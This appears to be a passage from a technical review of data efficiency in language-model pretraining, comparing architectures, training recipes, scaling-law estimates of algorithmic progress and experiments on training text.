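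A sparse model came out ahead in the equal-resource comparison of Li and colleagues, but it made fewer than five passes over its data, so that result does not contradict this one. Among diffusion models, which were not yet overfitting, the sparse version generally performed between the two dense ones. Stronger regularization might change the order again. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), which studied only dense models, lists mixture-of-experts among the most important open questions.

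Looped models, which reuse their layers as the Universal Transformer does, should suit this setting because the extra computation adds no parameters that could memorise the text. Q Labs, a research group that works on learning from limited data, uses looping in its language models. In *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026), ten layers in the middle of the network run five times for each token. But the baseline was also looped for the second half of its training, so the results don't show what looping contributes for text.

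Q Labs tested looping separately on chemical formulas. Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining*, removed one part of their method at a time and found that looping and the averaging of saved models accounted for most of the gain. Looping mattered more as the collection of formulas grew. Chemical formulas are very different from English, so the result may not carry over.

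### Gains from the recipe alone

Kim and colleagues kept a standard transformer and changed how they trained it. They jointly tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of passes over the text for each model size. The best weight decay for the largest models was 3.2, more than 30 times the usual value, and the best number of passes was only 8 to 16.

With these settings, larger models did better again. The loss fell towards a limit of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best model trained in the usual way. The 1.4-billion-parameter model was already within about 0.04 of the limit, so a larger model would have done little better.

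Averaging the predictions of several models helped more. Kim and colleagues trained models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the text. The averaged predictions of three models with 300 million parameters each beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size, possibly because each model picks up different features of the same text. The estimated limit for infinitely many infinitely large models is a loss of 3.17.

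At 200 million tokens, the best single model reduced the unique text needed by a factor of 2.09, and an average of five 1.4-billion-parameter models reduced it by a factor of 3.75. At the estimated limits, the factors are 2.29 and 5.17. The curves for up to 1.6 billion tokens suggest that these factors stay roughly constant as the amount of text grows.

A single model can keep most of the gain from averaging several, without the extra parameters. Kim and colleagues had eight models, each with 300 million parameters, generate text, then trained one new model of that size on this text together with the original. The new model kept 83% of the improvement from averaging.

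Mandal and colleagues reduce the compute needed to produce many models. They raise and lower the learning rate in cycles of two passes over the text and save a copy of the network at the end of each cycle. After the first few cycles, each copy also learns from the predictions of the previous one. The final prediction is a weighted average of the copies' predictions, with weights chosen on a small amount of separate text.

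The study trained a 1.8-billion-parameter network on 100 million tokens and measured the data saving against a reference curve from nanochat, a simple open-source training program.

| Training on 100 million tokens | Loss | Tokens nanochat would need |
|---|---|---|
| nanochat | 4.732 | 100 million |
| One ordinary pass | 3.802 | 230 million |
| Four ordinary passes | 3.365 | 400 million |
| Eight separate models, 32 passes each | 3.048 | 1.0 billion |
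| q0, 256 passes in total | 3.003 | 1.2 billion |
| q0, 960 passes in total | 2.987 | 1.29 billion |

Mandal and colleagues report the last row as a 12.9-fold gain in data efficiency. The second and third rows, which apply their method to two ordinary runs from the same paper, show that much of this gain comes from a weak starting point. A single ordinary pass by the Q Labs network already counts as a 2.3-fold gain. The best q0 result is about 3.2 times as data-efficient as four ordinary passes.

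*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* found that batch size, as well as the number of passes, affects how much a model can learn from repeated text. The best settings may need so many sequential training steps that a developer with a deadline could not use them even with unlimited hardware.

### Architecture against recipe

| Change | Unique tokens | Factor by which unique tokens fall |
|---|---|---|
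| Diffusion (Ni and colleagues) | 0.5 billion | About 3, on test scores |
| Both objectives (Samuel and Charpentier) | 0.25 billion | At most about 3, on test scores |
| Tuned weight decay (Kim and colleagues) | 0.2 billion | 2.1, on loss |
| The same, averaging five models | 0.2 billion | 3.75, on loss |
| q0 against four ordinary passes (Mandal and colleagues) | 0.1 billion | 3.2, on loss |

The factors are similar, but the evidence for the recipe is stronger. Kim and colleagues tuned the standard recipe before measuring what their changes added. The studies that favour diffusion or mixed objectives mostly compared them with left-to-right models that had little protection against overfitting. When Gao and colleagues added that protection, the left-to-right model performed better. All of these methods reduce overfitting, so the gains in the table probably overlap, and multiplying them would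 overstate the total.

Rankings on fixed text can also differ from rankings on fresh text. Prabhudesai and colleagues cite earlier single-pass studies in which diffusion models needed up to 16 times as much compute as left-to-right models to reach the same loss. Mixture-of-experts models do better than dense ones with the same compute when text is plentiful, but they came last after 96 passes over the same text. Regularization can also reverse a ranking, as it did for Kim's models with 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

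All these experiments used transformers. The nearest equivalent for recurrent networks is the older work with LSTMs on the Penn Treebank. Nobody has repeated that comparison of architectures at 100 million tokens or more with weight decay and dropout tuned separately for each, so it is still unclear whether a recurrent or hybrid network would learn more than a transformer from the same fixed text.

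## What do statistical estimates say about tokens and compute?

According to the best-known statistical estimate, the training compute a language model needs to reach a given perplexity halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The same estimate attributes about 94% of this gain to better use of text, but that share is unreliable. The data fit about equally well if all the progress came from better use of parameters, and a similar study of image recognition found mostly savings in compute.

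### A scaling law with dates in it

Ho and colleagues looked for a trend in published results rather than training models. They gathered more than 400 language models with known perplexities on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 or the Penn Treebank, including 25 that they tested themselves. The analysis needed each model's perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text, which were all available for about 231 models. The main analysis uses at most three models from any one paper, which removes about 50 of these.

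Ho and his co-authors then took the Chinchilla formula and let parameters and text become more effective every year, at a steady rate. With t for the number of years since a reference date, the formula becomes

L = (A/N^α) × e^(−α_year × t) + (B/D^β) × e^(−β_year × t)

The rates α_year and β_year describe how fast each term shrinks when models and training texts stay the same size. Dividing each rate by its exponent converts it into growth in efficiency:

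growth of effective parameters = α_year / α

growth of effective data = β_year / β

Effective compute grows at the sum of the two growth rates. For example, if the rate for data is 0.9 per year, one token is worth e^0.9, or about 2.5, tokens from the year before.

A and B have separate values for each benchmark. The main version leaves out E, the loss that no model can remove, because the data are too noisy to estimate it. To choose among 15 versions of the equation, the team fitted each one to all the models but one, predicted the result for the model left out, and repeated this for every model. The chosen version explained about 91% of the variation in the left-out results.

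This version includes only a model's size, training text and date, not its architecture, so any improvement over time counts as algorithmic progress.

### How fast compute needs fell

In the March 2024 preprint, the chosen equation gave a halving time of 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5–14.3). For the version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year, Ho and colleagues corrected errors in the data and pooled results from a more varied set of equations. The chosen equation now gives 6.1 months (90% interval: 3.3–11.3), and the pooled estimate is 7.5 months. They still summarise the result as about 8 months, but the interval in the abstract has widened from 5–14 months to 2–22 months.

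The pooled rate implies a 22,000-fold gain in compute efficiency over the nine years from 2014 to 2023. The compute developers used grew about a million-fold in the same period. Ho and colleagues warn that their data do not directly show even a 10,000-fold gain, and Gundlach and colleagues later tried to account for the 22,000-fold figure by experiment.

### Where the 94% comes from

The preprint's estimates are α_year = 0.004, α = 0.068, β_year = 0.036 and β = 0.040. They imply these growth rates:

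parameters: 0.004 / 0.068 = 0.059 a year, doubling in about 12 years

data: 0.036 / 0.040 = 0.90 a year, doubling in about 9 months

The sum is 0.96, and data efficiency makes up 94% of it. In the earlier notation, nearly all the growth would be in m, the worth of a token, so nearly all the gain in compute would also be a saving in text. In the published version, α_year is −0.001, so parameters become very slightly less effective over time and data efficiency accounts for 101% of the growth.

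These rates imply far larger token savings than any experiment has shown. At 0.90 a year, a billion tokens in 2023 would have been as effective as 3.3 trillion in 2014, a factor of about 3,300. The published constants imply a factor of roughly 90,000. In the comparison on books, by contrast, the transformer needed about half as many tokens as the simplified LSTM.

### Dividing the credit between two models

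Ho and colleagues also used the fitted equation to explain why particular models did better than earlier ones. The credit for each change depends on what else has already changed. Suppose that more text and better methods together lower a loss from 4.0 to 3.0. Adding the text first might lower it by 0.7, leaving 0.3 for the methods. Changing the methods first might lower it by 0.5, leaving 0.5 for the text. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages each change's contribution over all possible orders, which here gives 0.6 to text and 0.4 to methods.

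Four factors give 24 orders to average. The table shows results for some pairs of models, with the published version's figure for data efficiency in the last column.

| Change | Larger model | More text | Parameter efficiency | Data efficiency | Data efficiency, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 12.7% | 46.5% | 4.9% | 35.9% | 43.8% |
| LSTM (2016) to transformer (2018) | 79.3% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 18.1% | 17.9% |
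| LSTM (2016) to GPT-3 (2021) | 64.1% | 25.2% | 1.4% | 9.3% | 10.3% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 (2021) | 56.8% | 35.9% | 0.8% | 6.4% | 7.4% |

Across all the pairs, Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement to larger models and more text, and 5% to 40% to better algorithms. The published table omits parameter efficiency because its share of the improvement was almost always zero.

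The 18.1% in the second row is credit for the two years between the LSTM and the transformer, because the equation doesn't include architecture. The row therefore doesn't show that the transformer's main benefit was to learn more from text. The division between 2.7% and 18.1% also comes from the same fitted rates as the 94%, so the Shapley values aren't separate evidence for the split.

### Two rates that can trade places

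The preprint's 95% intervals for the two yearly rates, −0.058 to 0.032 for α_year and −0.002 to 0.080 for β_year, both include zero. The published version gives a 90% interval of 0.017 to 0.082 for β_year, which excludes zero, but its text still describes neither rate as significant at the 5% level.

Ho and colleagues used bootstrapping to see how the rates depend on each other, fitting the equation to 1,000 random resamples of the data. When the estimate of one rate was high, the estimate of the other tended to be low.

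A collection of losses and dates can establish how fast the loss falls without showing whether the fall came from the parameter term or the data term. At the reference point, each term is about half of the predicted loss, so with α_year at 0.004 and β_year at 0.036, the loss falls by their average, 2% a year. Swapping the two rates would leave that 2% unchanged, but parameter efficiency would double every 16 months and data efficiency only every 7 years, and the share of progress due to data would drop from 94% to 16%.

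Model sizes and training texts also grew over the same years, which makes the terms harder to separate. Ho and colleagues tested two versions of the equation that allow only one kind of progress. The lowest prediction error for each version, across the settings they tried, was as follows:

| Progress allowed in | Error on held-out models |
|---|---|
| Both parameters and data | 0.0468 |
| Data only | 0.0467 |
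| Parameters only | 0.0461 |
| Neither | 0.0629 |

Some progress clearly took place, since the statistical model with no progress predicts the results much worse than the other versions. But the version with no gains in data efficiency predicts them at least as well as the version in which all progress came from data efficiency.

The same instability appears when the team changes the analysis in other ways. The next table shows the results of the calculation behind the 94% for other sets of constants in the two versions of the paper. A share above 100% means parameters became less effective over time.

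| Analysis | Parameter efficiency, change per year | Data efficiency, factor per year | Share due to data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, main | +6% | 2.5 | 94% |
| Preprint, allowing for similar results within a paper | +41% | 1.7 | 60% |
| Published, main | −1% | 3.5 | 101% |
| Published, only models trained on the benchmark's training text but not its test text | +19% | 3.2 | 87% |
| Published, with a term for transformers | −34% | 18 | 117% |
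| Published, counting processed tokens | −41% | 49 | 116% |

When the statistical model includes a term for transformers, it implies that a parameter in 2023 was worth about a ninetieth of one in 2012, which is implausible. Estimates of the combined growth in compute efficiency vary less than estimates of either part, but they still differ by a factor of about four across these rows.

Anson Ho, the study's lead author, has since called the split weak evidence. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he writes that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shift most of the estimated gains to parameters instead.

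### Better text or better use of text

Even a precise estimate of data efficiency would not measure architecture alone, because the equation can't distinguish better use of text from better text.

The benchmarks make this problem worse because the WikiText test sets consist of Wikipedia articles. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter copy of GPT-3, in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources lowered WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59 without adding any training tokens. They estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. At that rate, changing the training text lowered perplexity by as much as nearly four years of algorithmic progress would.

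Tokenization can have a similar effect. Switching from whole words to parts of words cut perplexity by about 30% in one pre-GPT-2 LSTM, with the architecture otherwise unchanged. The team expects this switch to appear in the data as a single jump around the time of the first GPT models, which could exaggerate progress in those years. Adding a term for vocabulary size barely changed the halving time, but vocabularies on each benchmark were mostly similar, which limited what the test could detect.

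Longer contexts also lower perplexity. By a rough calculation in the paper, their yearly effect on loss could be 10% to 60% as large as the effect of all algorithmic progress. Some of this benefit comes from architecture, since transformers use long contexts better than LSTMs do, but the equation attributes it to the passage of time.

### One pass or seven hundred

In the main analysis, D counts unique tokens. For an LSTM like the one Merity and colleagues trained for 750 passes over the Penn Treebank, D would be 0.9 million, even though the model processed 690 million tokens in training.

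Counting unique tokens makes early models look very data-efficient, because many of them trained for hundreds of passes on a small benchmark collection, whereas later models often made about one pass over a large web collection. This hides some of the later improvement in how much models learn from each processed token. The apparent efficiency of early models also reflects dropout and repetition, as well as architecture.

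Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis with other definitions of D. With processed tokens, the halving time for compute falls from 6.1 months to 3.0, with an interval of 0.9 to 22.0. That calculation leaves out about 100 models because their papers don't give the number of passes. Assuming a single pass for those models, which is a poor assumption for small collections, lowers the estimate to 1.7 months, but the interval then includes no progress at all.

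A third definition counts repeated tokens but gives less weight to later passes, as in the formula from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. The resulting estimate is 3.4 months without the models whose number of passes is unknown and 5.8 months with them. This is probably the most sensible definition, but it requires the number of passes, which many of the older papers don't report.

### What the fit attributes to transformers

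To estimate the transformer's contribution, Ho and colleagues added a factor that lowers the predicted loss of every transformer by the same percentage. The collection has 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks. They estimated the reduction at 5.4%, with a 90% interval of 3.8% to 6.9%.

The preprint estimated that an older architecture would need 7.2 times as much compute to make up the difference, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. The published version gives 9.6 times, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5, which is equivalent to about two years of progress at the average rate. A 5.4% reduction in loss requires this much compute because loss falls slowly with compute in this fit. The published estimate implies that each doubling of compute lowers the loss by only about 1.7%.

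These factors apply at 10^25 operations. At 10^22, the published estimate is a factor of 8.4, far below the 360-fold gap that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to about that scale from small LSTMs and transformers. The difference is partly due to the equation, which uses a fixed percentage for transformers, so their loss can't fall more steeply with scale. Another version has separate exponents for transformers. Its lowest prediction error was 0.0438, compared with 0.0468 for the main version, which is slight evidence that the advantage changes with scale.

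The factor of 9.6 can't be converted into a token saving either. The equation shrinks the parameter term and the data term by the same percentage, so the fit can't show which of them the transformer improved. Any estimate of the saving would also depend heavily on the data exponent. In this fit the exponent is 0.018, so shrinking the data term by 5.4% has the same effect as training on 22 times as much text. With the exponent of 0.28 printed in the Chinchilla paper, it has the same effect as training on 1.2 times as much.

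### The opposite answer for images

Two members of the same team had already applied a similar method to image recognition and reached the opposite conclusion. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) analysed models tested on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Its formula for accuracy multiplies two S-shaped curves, one for effective compute and one for effective data, so a shortage of either can limit accuracy.

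Effective compute grew at an estimated rate of about 101% a year, doubling roughly every nine months. Effective data grew at about 38% a year, with a 95% interval of −47% to 134%, so it may not have grown at all. Measured by Shapley values, methods that saved compute explained 4 to 11 times as much of the improvement as methods that saved data. Epoch AI, the research group where both studies originated, summarises this by saying that compute-saving methods account for more than three quarters of algorithmic progress.

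Images and text may really differ in this respect, but the two studies also divide progress differently. The image study has one term for all training compute, including the number of passes over the data, and another for only the number of distinct images. A method that halves the passes needed therefore counts as saving compute. The language study has no compute term, so a method that speeds up learning has to count as better parameters or better data.

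Erdil and Besiroglu also had trouble estimating the effect of data. Their data constants took unrealistic values in about 5% of resamples unless they added an assumption that kept the constants small. The language study probably has a similar weakness, because many of its early models trained only on a benchmark's own text, which leaves few dataset sizes for estimating how loss depends on the amount of data.

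### Differences between developers

The language study assumes that all models published at the same time are equally efficient, although some developers have better methods than others. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that this assumption could seriously distort the estimated rate.

Suppose two developers reach the same loss in the same year, one with 10 billion tokens and good methods, the other with 100 billion tokens and poor ones. If the fit doesn't account for the difference in methods, ten times as much text appears to make no difference, so the estimate of the data exponent β is too small. The fit then attributes more of the fall in loss over the years to the date, which makes β_year too large. The growth of data efficiency is β_year divided by β, so both errors exaggerate progress. If the developers with the most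 text also have the best methods, the fit attributes some of the effect of those methods to text and understates progress.

For a simplified equation with only the data term, Whitfill derives the size of the first error:

estimated β = true β × (1 + c/V)

Here V is the variance between models in the logarithm of the amount of training text, after removing the trend over time, and c is the covariance of that detrended logarithm with the hidden quality of the methods. If models with better methods tend to use less text, c is negative and the estimate is too low.

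Whitfill tested this with simulations that used the actual dates and text sizes from the language study and a true growth rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between text and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

The correlation could plausibly be positive or negative. A company with a strong data team may also have strong researchers, but a company that is already ahead has less reason to gather more text. Whitfill sees a hint of a negative correlation in the estimates of β, which is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the language study. Taken directly, the gap would mean that the study overstates progress about ninefold, though Whitfill calls this a first-pass figure.

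The ninefold figure is probably too high, because the two exponents measure different things. The experimental exponent applies only to the small part of the loss that more text can remove. The language study's formula has no floor, and its exponent applies to about half of the whole loss. For a model like Chinchilla, 1% more text lowers the loss by 0.014% to 0.024% according to the experimental formulas and by about 0.02% according to the language study, so the two nearly agree at that size. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens, the experimental formulas give about 0.07%, so a gap remains at smaller sizes. Ho and colleagues tried adding a floor, but the fit put it at zero for WikiText-103, which would make the text perfectly predictable.

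Ho accepted the general criticism in 2026, calling it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Epoch AI still published Ho's best guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. That guess includes training after pretraining, and Ho thinks much of the gain comes from better data. Several different methods all show fast progress, which is one reason to still expect it.

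The newer estimates do not separate savings in tokens from savings in parameters. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a common scale of capability and looks for later models that match earlier ones with less compute. Its main method gives a sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, and its direct comparisons of individual models give factors from 2 to 400. Because it starts from total training compute, it can't show whether a newer model needed fewer tokens or only fewer parameters.

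## What do controlled experiments attribute the progress to?

Controlled experiments attribute most of the gain in compute efficiency to the switch from LSTMs to transformers and to better training text. The known changes to models and training multiply to a gain of about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, compared with the statistical estimate of 22,000-fold. Some of that gain did not reduce the need for text. A 2022 correction to how developers chose model size greatly reduced the compute needed for a given loss, but tripled or quadrupled the tokens needed. The loss of OpenAI's models has fallen much faster in 2026 than before, but the company's published curve doesn't include the number of training tokens.

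### Rebuilding the total

The 22,000-fold estimate came from fitting a trend to published results, which can't identify the innovations responsible. Gundlach and colleagues started from the innovations instead. They measured some gains in small models, took others from earlier studies, and extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their compute level for 2023. Their total has three factors:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360 (before rounding)

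The factor of 352 comes from replacing LSTMs with transformers sized by Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 rule. The 3.7 comes from resizing those transformers as the Chinchilla paper recommended. The 2.6 covers everything else, mainly an assumed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts and about 1.3 for newer components such as RMSNorm and rotary encoding. On a logarithmic scale, where factors add, the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the total, the resizing for 16% and the rest for 12%.

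The 352 is close to the 360-fold gap calculated earlier from the same experiments only by coincidence. The 360 compares an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^22 operations with a modern transformer. Gundlach and colleagues seem to have calculated their total by starting from the transformer's compute instead. By their fitted curves, an LSTM would need about 1,400 times as much compute, close to 352 × 3.7, to match an old-style transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 operations.

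The gains are far smaller in small models. At about 10^15 operations, the measured advantage over an LSTM is 7.9-fold. Multiplying this by published estimates of 2 for mixture-of-experts, 3 for better text and 1.6 for tokenizers gives a 76-fold gain. Excluding text and tokenizers, as the main total does, the gain at 10^16 operations is only about 20-fold. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the 20-fold gain is less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would bring in ten years.

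The gap between 3,360 and 22,000 is a factor of 6.5. Tokenizers and training text could explain most of it. Gundlach and colleagues take factors of 1.68 for tokenizers and 3 for text from the literature, which would bring the total to about 17,000. There may also be no gap, because their sensitivity range of 485 to 35,860 includes 22,000. That range widens to between 17 and 2.16 million if the whole LSTM curve moves with the exponent instead of staying fixed at 10^16 operations.

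Part of the yearly progress in such a total requires no new ideas. Suppose developers adopt mixture-of-experts transformers once and then only increase compute, by the historical factor of about 4.1 a year. The models' efficiency would appear to grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage over LSTMs widens with compute, but it would stay at a factor of 2 relative to an ordinary transformer.

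Davidson proposes removing this effect by training the new methods with last year's compute. In a hypothetical example, a developer triples its compute and finds that last year's methods would need 3.3 times as much to match the new model. At last year's scale, the old methods would need only 2.5 times as much compute to match the new ones.

### Which gains reduce the need for text

The table lists the components of the reconstruction and the two that Gundlach and colleagues left out. The last column is based on the experiments in earlier sections and the calculations below.

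| Change | Gain in compute | Tokens needed for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | Lower: half as many in the test on books, perhaps 3 to 19 times fewer at large scale |
| 2020 sizing rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | Higher: about 4 times as many |
| Normalization, rotary encoding, SwiGLU and learning-rate schedule | About 1.3 | Slightly lower |
| Mixture-of-experts | 2 (assumed) | Almost unchanged if the developer minimises compute |
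| Tokenizers | Up to 1.68 (left out) | Lower, but with no less text |
| Selection of training text | Up to 3 (left out) | Lower, but often with more raw text |

A better tokenizer fits the same text into fewer tokens. If a book takes 168,000 tokens with one tokenizer and 100,000 with another, a model using the second trains on fewer tokens but still needs the whole book. The historical gain may also be smaller than this factor of 1.68. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a sceptical essay, argues that the figure probably comes from using an English-only tokenizer on multilingual text, a mistake that developers were not making.

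### A compute saving that used more text

With ten times the compute, the rule Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 gives a model 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as much training text. The constants in the Chinchilla paper imply a model 2.8 times as large and 3.5 times as much text. Gundlach and colleagues cite later studies that traced the error in the 2020 rule to the small size of the models tested, the omission of embedding parameters from the parameter count, and a warm-up period of fixed length.

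Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, is a good example of the older approach. It had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, barely more than one per parameter. With the printed constants, its parameter term is 0.052 and its data term is 0.251, so its loss is

1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993

Limited training text accounts for more than four fifths of the loss above the irreducible minimum. A smaller model trained on more text could reach the same loss of 1.993 with less compute.

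To find the cheapest one, note that making the model 1% larger costs as much compute as making the text 1% longer. At the cheapest point, both changes must lower the loss by the same amount, or it would pay to shift compute from one to the other. That happens when

α × parameter term = β × data term

The two terms still have to add up to 0.303, so the parameter term must be 0.137, which corresponds to 16.3 billion parameters, and the data term must be 0.166, which corresponds to 1.31 trillion tokens. Training this model takes 1.28 × 10^23 operations, 3.9 times fewer than the 5.04 × 10^23 for Gopher, but uses 4.4 times as many tokens as Gopher did.

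The next table shows this example and the one behind the factor of 3.7 in the reconstruction. The calculations are not in either paper.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sized by the 2020 rule | 50 billion | 43 billion | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| Cheapest model with the same loss | 3.2 billion | 183 billion | 3.5 × 10^21 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
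| Cheapest model with the same loss | 16.3 billion | 1.31 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 |

The direction of these changes is clear, but their size depends on the disputed constants. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, matching Gopher takes 2.0 times less compute and 3.0 times as many tokens. The factor of 3.7 in the reconstruction would also fall, to about 2.4.

If the correction contributed a factor smaller than 3.7, the total would still be 3,360, because the switch to transformers would have contributed correspondingly more. Gundlach and colleagues gave their LSTMs and transformers the same generous ratio of tokens to parameters, and used the 2020 rule only to divide the total between the switch and the correction. The token savings listed for transformers also assume well-sized models, so the correction does not cancel them.

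Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which sizing rule developers followed. Gopher is some evidence that developers didn't follow the 2020 rule exactly. For Gopher's compute, that rule gives about 720 billion parameters and 115 billion tokens. A model of that size, trained on that many tokens, would have used about 13 times as much compute as necessary, whereas Gopher used 3.9 times as much as necessary. Developers may therefore have gained less from the correction than the formula predicts.

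### Small models and long training

After 2022, many developers went well past the compute-optimal amount of text, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

By the same formula, a model half the size of the 16.3-billion-parameter model that matches Gopher would need 3.2 trillion training tokens to reach the same loss. That is 2.4 times as many as the larger model needs and more than ten times as many as Gopher was trained on. Training the smaller model would take only 21% more compute, and each use of the finished model would take half as much.

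Patel and Han write that the leading models now train on up to 100 times the compute-optimal amount of text for their size. They attribute this to the cost of running the models, both for users and during reinforcement learning, when a model has to generate huge numbers of answers. If the optimum is 20 tokens per parameter, 100 times that is 2,000. Some small models exceed this, such as SmolLM3, the 3-billion-parameter model Cartesia used for comparison, which trained on about 3,700 tokens per parameter.

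A model can use compute more efficiently than an older one while training on far more text. Epoch AI's review of the evidence compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3. The newer model scores much higher on MMLU with about the same training compute, which Epoch AI converts into a compute efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year. But gpt-oss-20b uses about 3.6 billion parameters for each token, while GPT-3 used 175 billion, so if their training compute is equal, gpt-oss-20b processed nearly 50 times as many tokens.

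### Crossing model recipes with text collections

Unlike Gundlach and colleagues, Patel and Han experimented with training text, in a study published in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public text collection and a published model recipe, which included the architecture, optimizer and training settings. They then trained models using recipes and text from different years, with up to 10^19 operations.

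The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The earliest collection is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest collections come from much larger web crawls and are filtered more carefully. For UltraFineWeb, for example, a classifier selects pages it predicts will improve a model's performance. Patel and Han scored the trained models with OLMES, a group of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, and repeated some runs with different random seeds to reduce noise.

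At 10^19 operations, improvements in text from 2019 to 2025 were worth a factor of 12.0 in compute, and improvements in model recipes were worth a factor of 3.7 (unrelated to the Chinchilla factor). On a logarithmic scale, text accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain.

Improvements to the recipe and the text hardly depended on each other. A formula that adds one effect for each explains 88% of the variation in test scores. If the factors can therefore be multiplied, the combined improvement is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

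This is consistent with the large share of progress that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the transformer. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so Patel and Han's comparison starts after the biggest architectural change. Both studies find that later changes to the model saved fairly little compute at the scales tested. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reviews the literature and reaches a similar figure. It estimates that, apart from the transformer and the corrected sizing rule, changes to the learning algorithm since 2018 have probably reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10.

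The saving in tokens implied by the factor of 12 depends on how better text helps. If it only makes each token worth 12 old ones, a developer who minimises compute needs 12 times fewer tokens. If it makes parameters and tokens more effective to the same degree, the saving is the square root of 12, about 3.5. The second case is plausible because a small model has little storage capacity, and cleaner text wastes less of it. For the model recipes, the corresponding savings are 3.7 and 1.9.

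Patel and Han think model research mattered mainly because it made large training runs possible, by preventing failures and reducing the demands on memory and communication between processors. Their small runs could not measure that benefit, because these problems mostly appear at larger scale.

### Fewer tokens, more raw text

Filtering reduces the number of tokens a model needs to train on, but it also discards text. If a filter keeps one page in ten, and each token it keeps is worth five unfiltered ones, the model needs a fifth as many training tokens, but the developer has to collect twice as much raw text.

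Patel and Han's experiment was too small for this to matter. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 operations is enough to train on about 5.8 billion tokens, fewer than even OpenWebText contains. With 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a model would need about 208 billion tokens, or 23 passes over OpenWebText.

The most heavily filtered modern collections would eventually run short too. Patel and Han warn that aggressive filtering can force a large model to make dozens of passes over the same text, which gives worse results than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. They also expect large models to gain less from filtering, because a model with spare capacity can learn from good text without being harmed much by bad text. Training far beyond the compute-optimal amount makes a shortage of filtered text more likely.

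DataComp-LM, a 2024 study summarised by Gundlach and colleagues, compared text collections in larger runs, of 10^20 to 10^22 operations. It claimed a tenfold gain in efficiency for its new collection, while most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another. The tenfold gain is close to Patel and Han's twelvefold one, although the baselines differ, so the benefit of better text doesn't seem to disappear by 10^22 operations. The factor of three is probably a better guide to what developers gained by switching between ordinary web collections.

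Test scores may also exaggerate the benefit, because a classifier that selects pages resembling good answers to questions will help most on tests made of questions. Patel and Han could not check this by comparing losses, since their models trained on different text.

### Two explanations for very fast progress

Epoch AI's review collects estimates of yearly progress in pretraining that range from 1.1 to 300 times. It considers even a tenfold yearly rate hard to explain by architecture. At that rate, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model released nearly six years later in 2024, would differ a million-fold in efficiency, and their designs are too similar to account for a gap that large.

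According to the review, the two likely reasons for the high estimates are better data and a few innovations whose benefit grows with compute, though neither is fully convincing. The second explanation relies on an earlier version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues, which estimated a total gain of more than 20,000-fold at 10^23 operations. Better data fits recent history more easily, because capabilities kept improving during a year when training compute grew little.

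Much of that data now comes from other models. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The review's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. But the larger model first had to train on ordinary text, so distillation does not reduce the text needed to reach that level of performance for the first time.

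*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* tries to divide up one well-documented saving. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and nanochat, the open-source program Q Labs used as a reference, can match its test scores for $73. The essay suggests this breakdown of the roughly 600-fold drop:

| Source of the saving | Guessed factor | Effect on tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | None |
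| Better use of the hardware | 2.5 | None |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | Partly lower |
| Better text | 8 | Lower, though filtering discards text |

The factors are rough guesses, and the last column is not in the essay. If the factors are about right, a 600-fold fall in cost includes at most a 40-fold fall in training tokens. The actual fall in tokens is probably much smaller, because some of the gain from algorithms and text comes from better use of parameters.

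### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI's record of its own pretraining loss, which Pachocki published in November 2026, avoids several of these problems because it measures loss rather than test scores and uses the same sample of code throughout. Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham, writing for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The yearly improvement in perplexity rose from about 2% to 14%.

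overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the values. Loss has fallen below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics.

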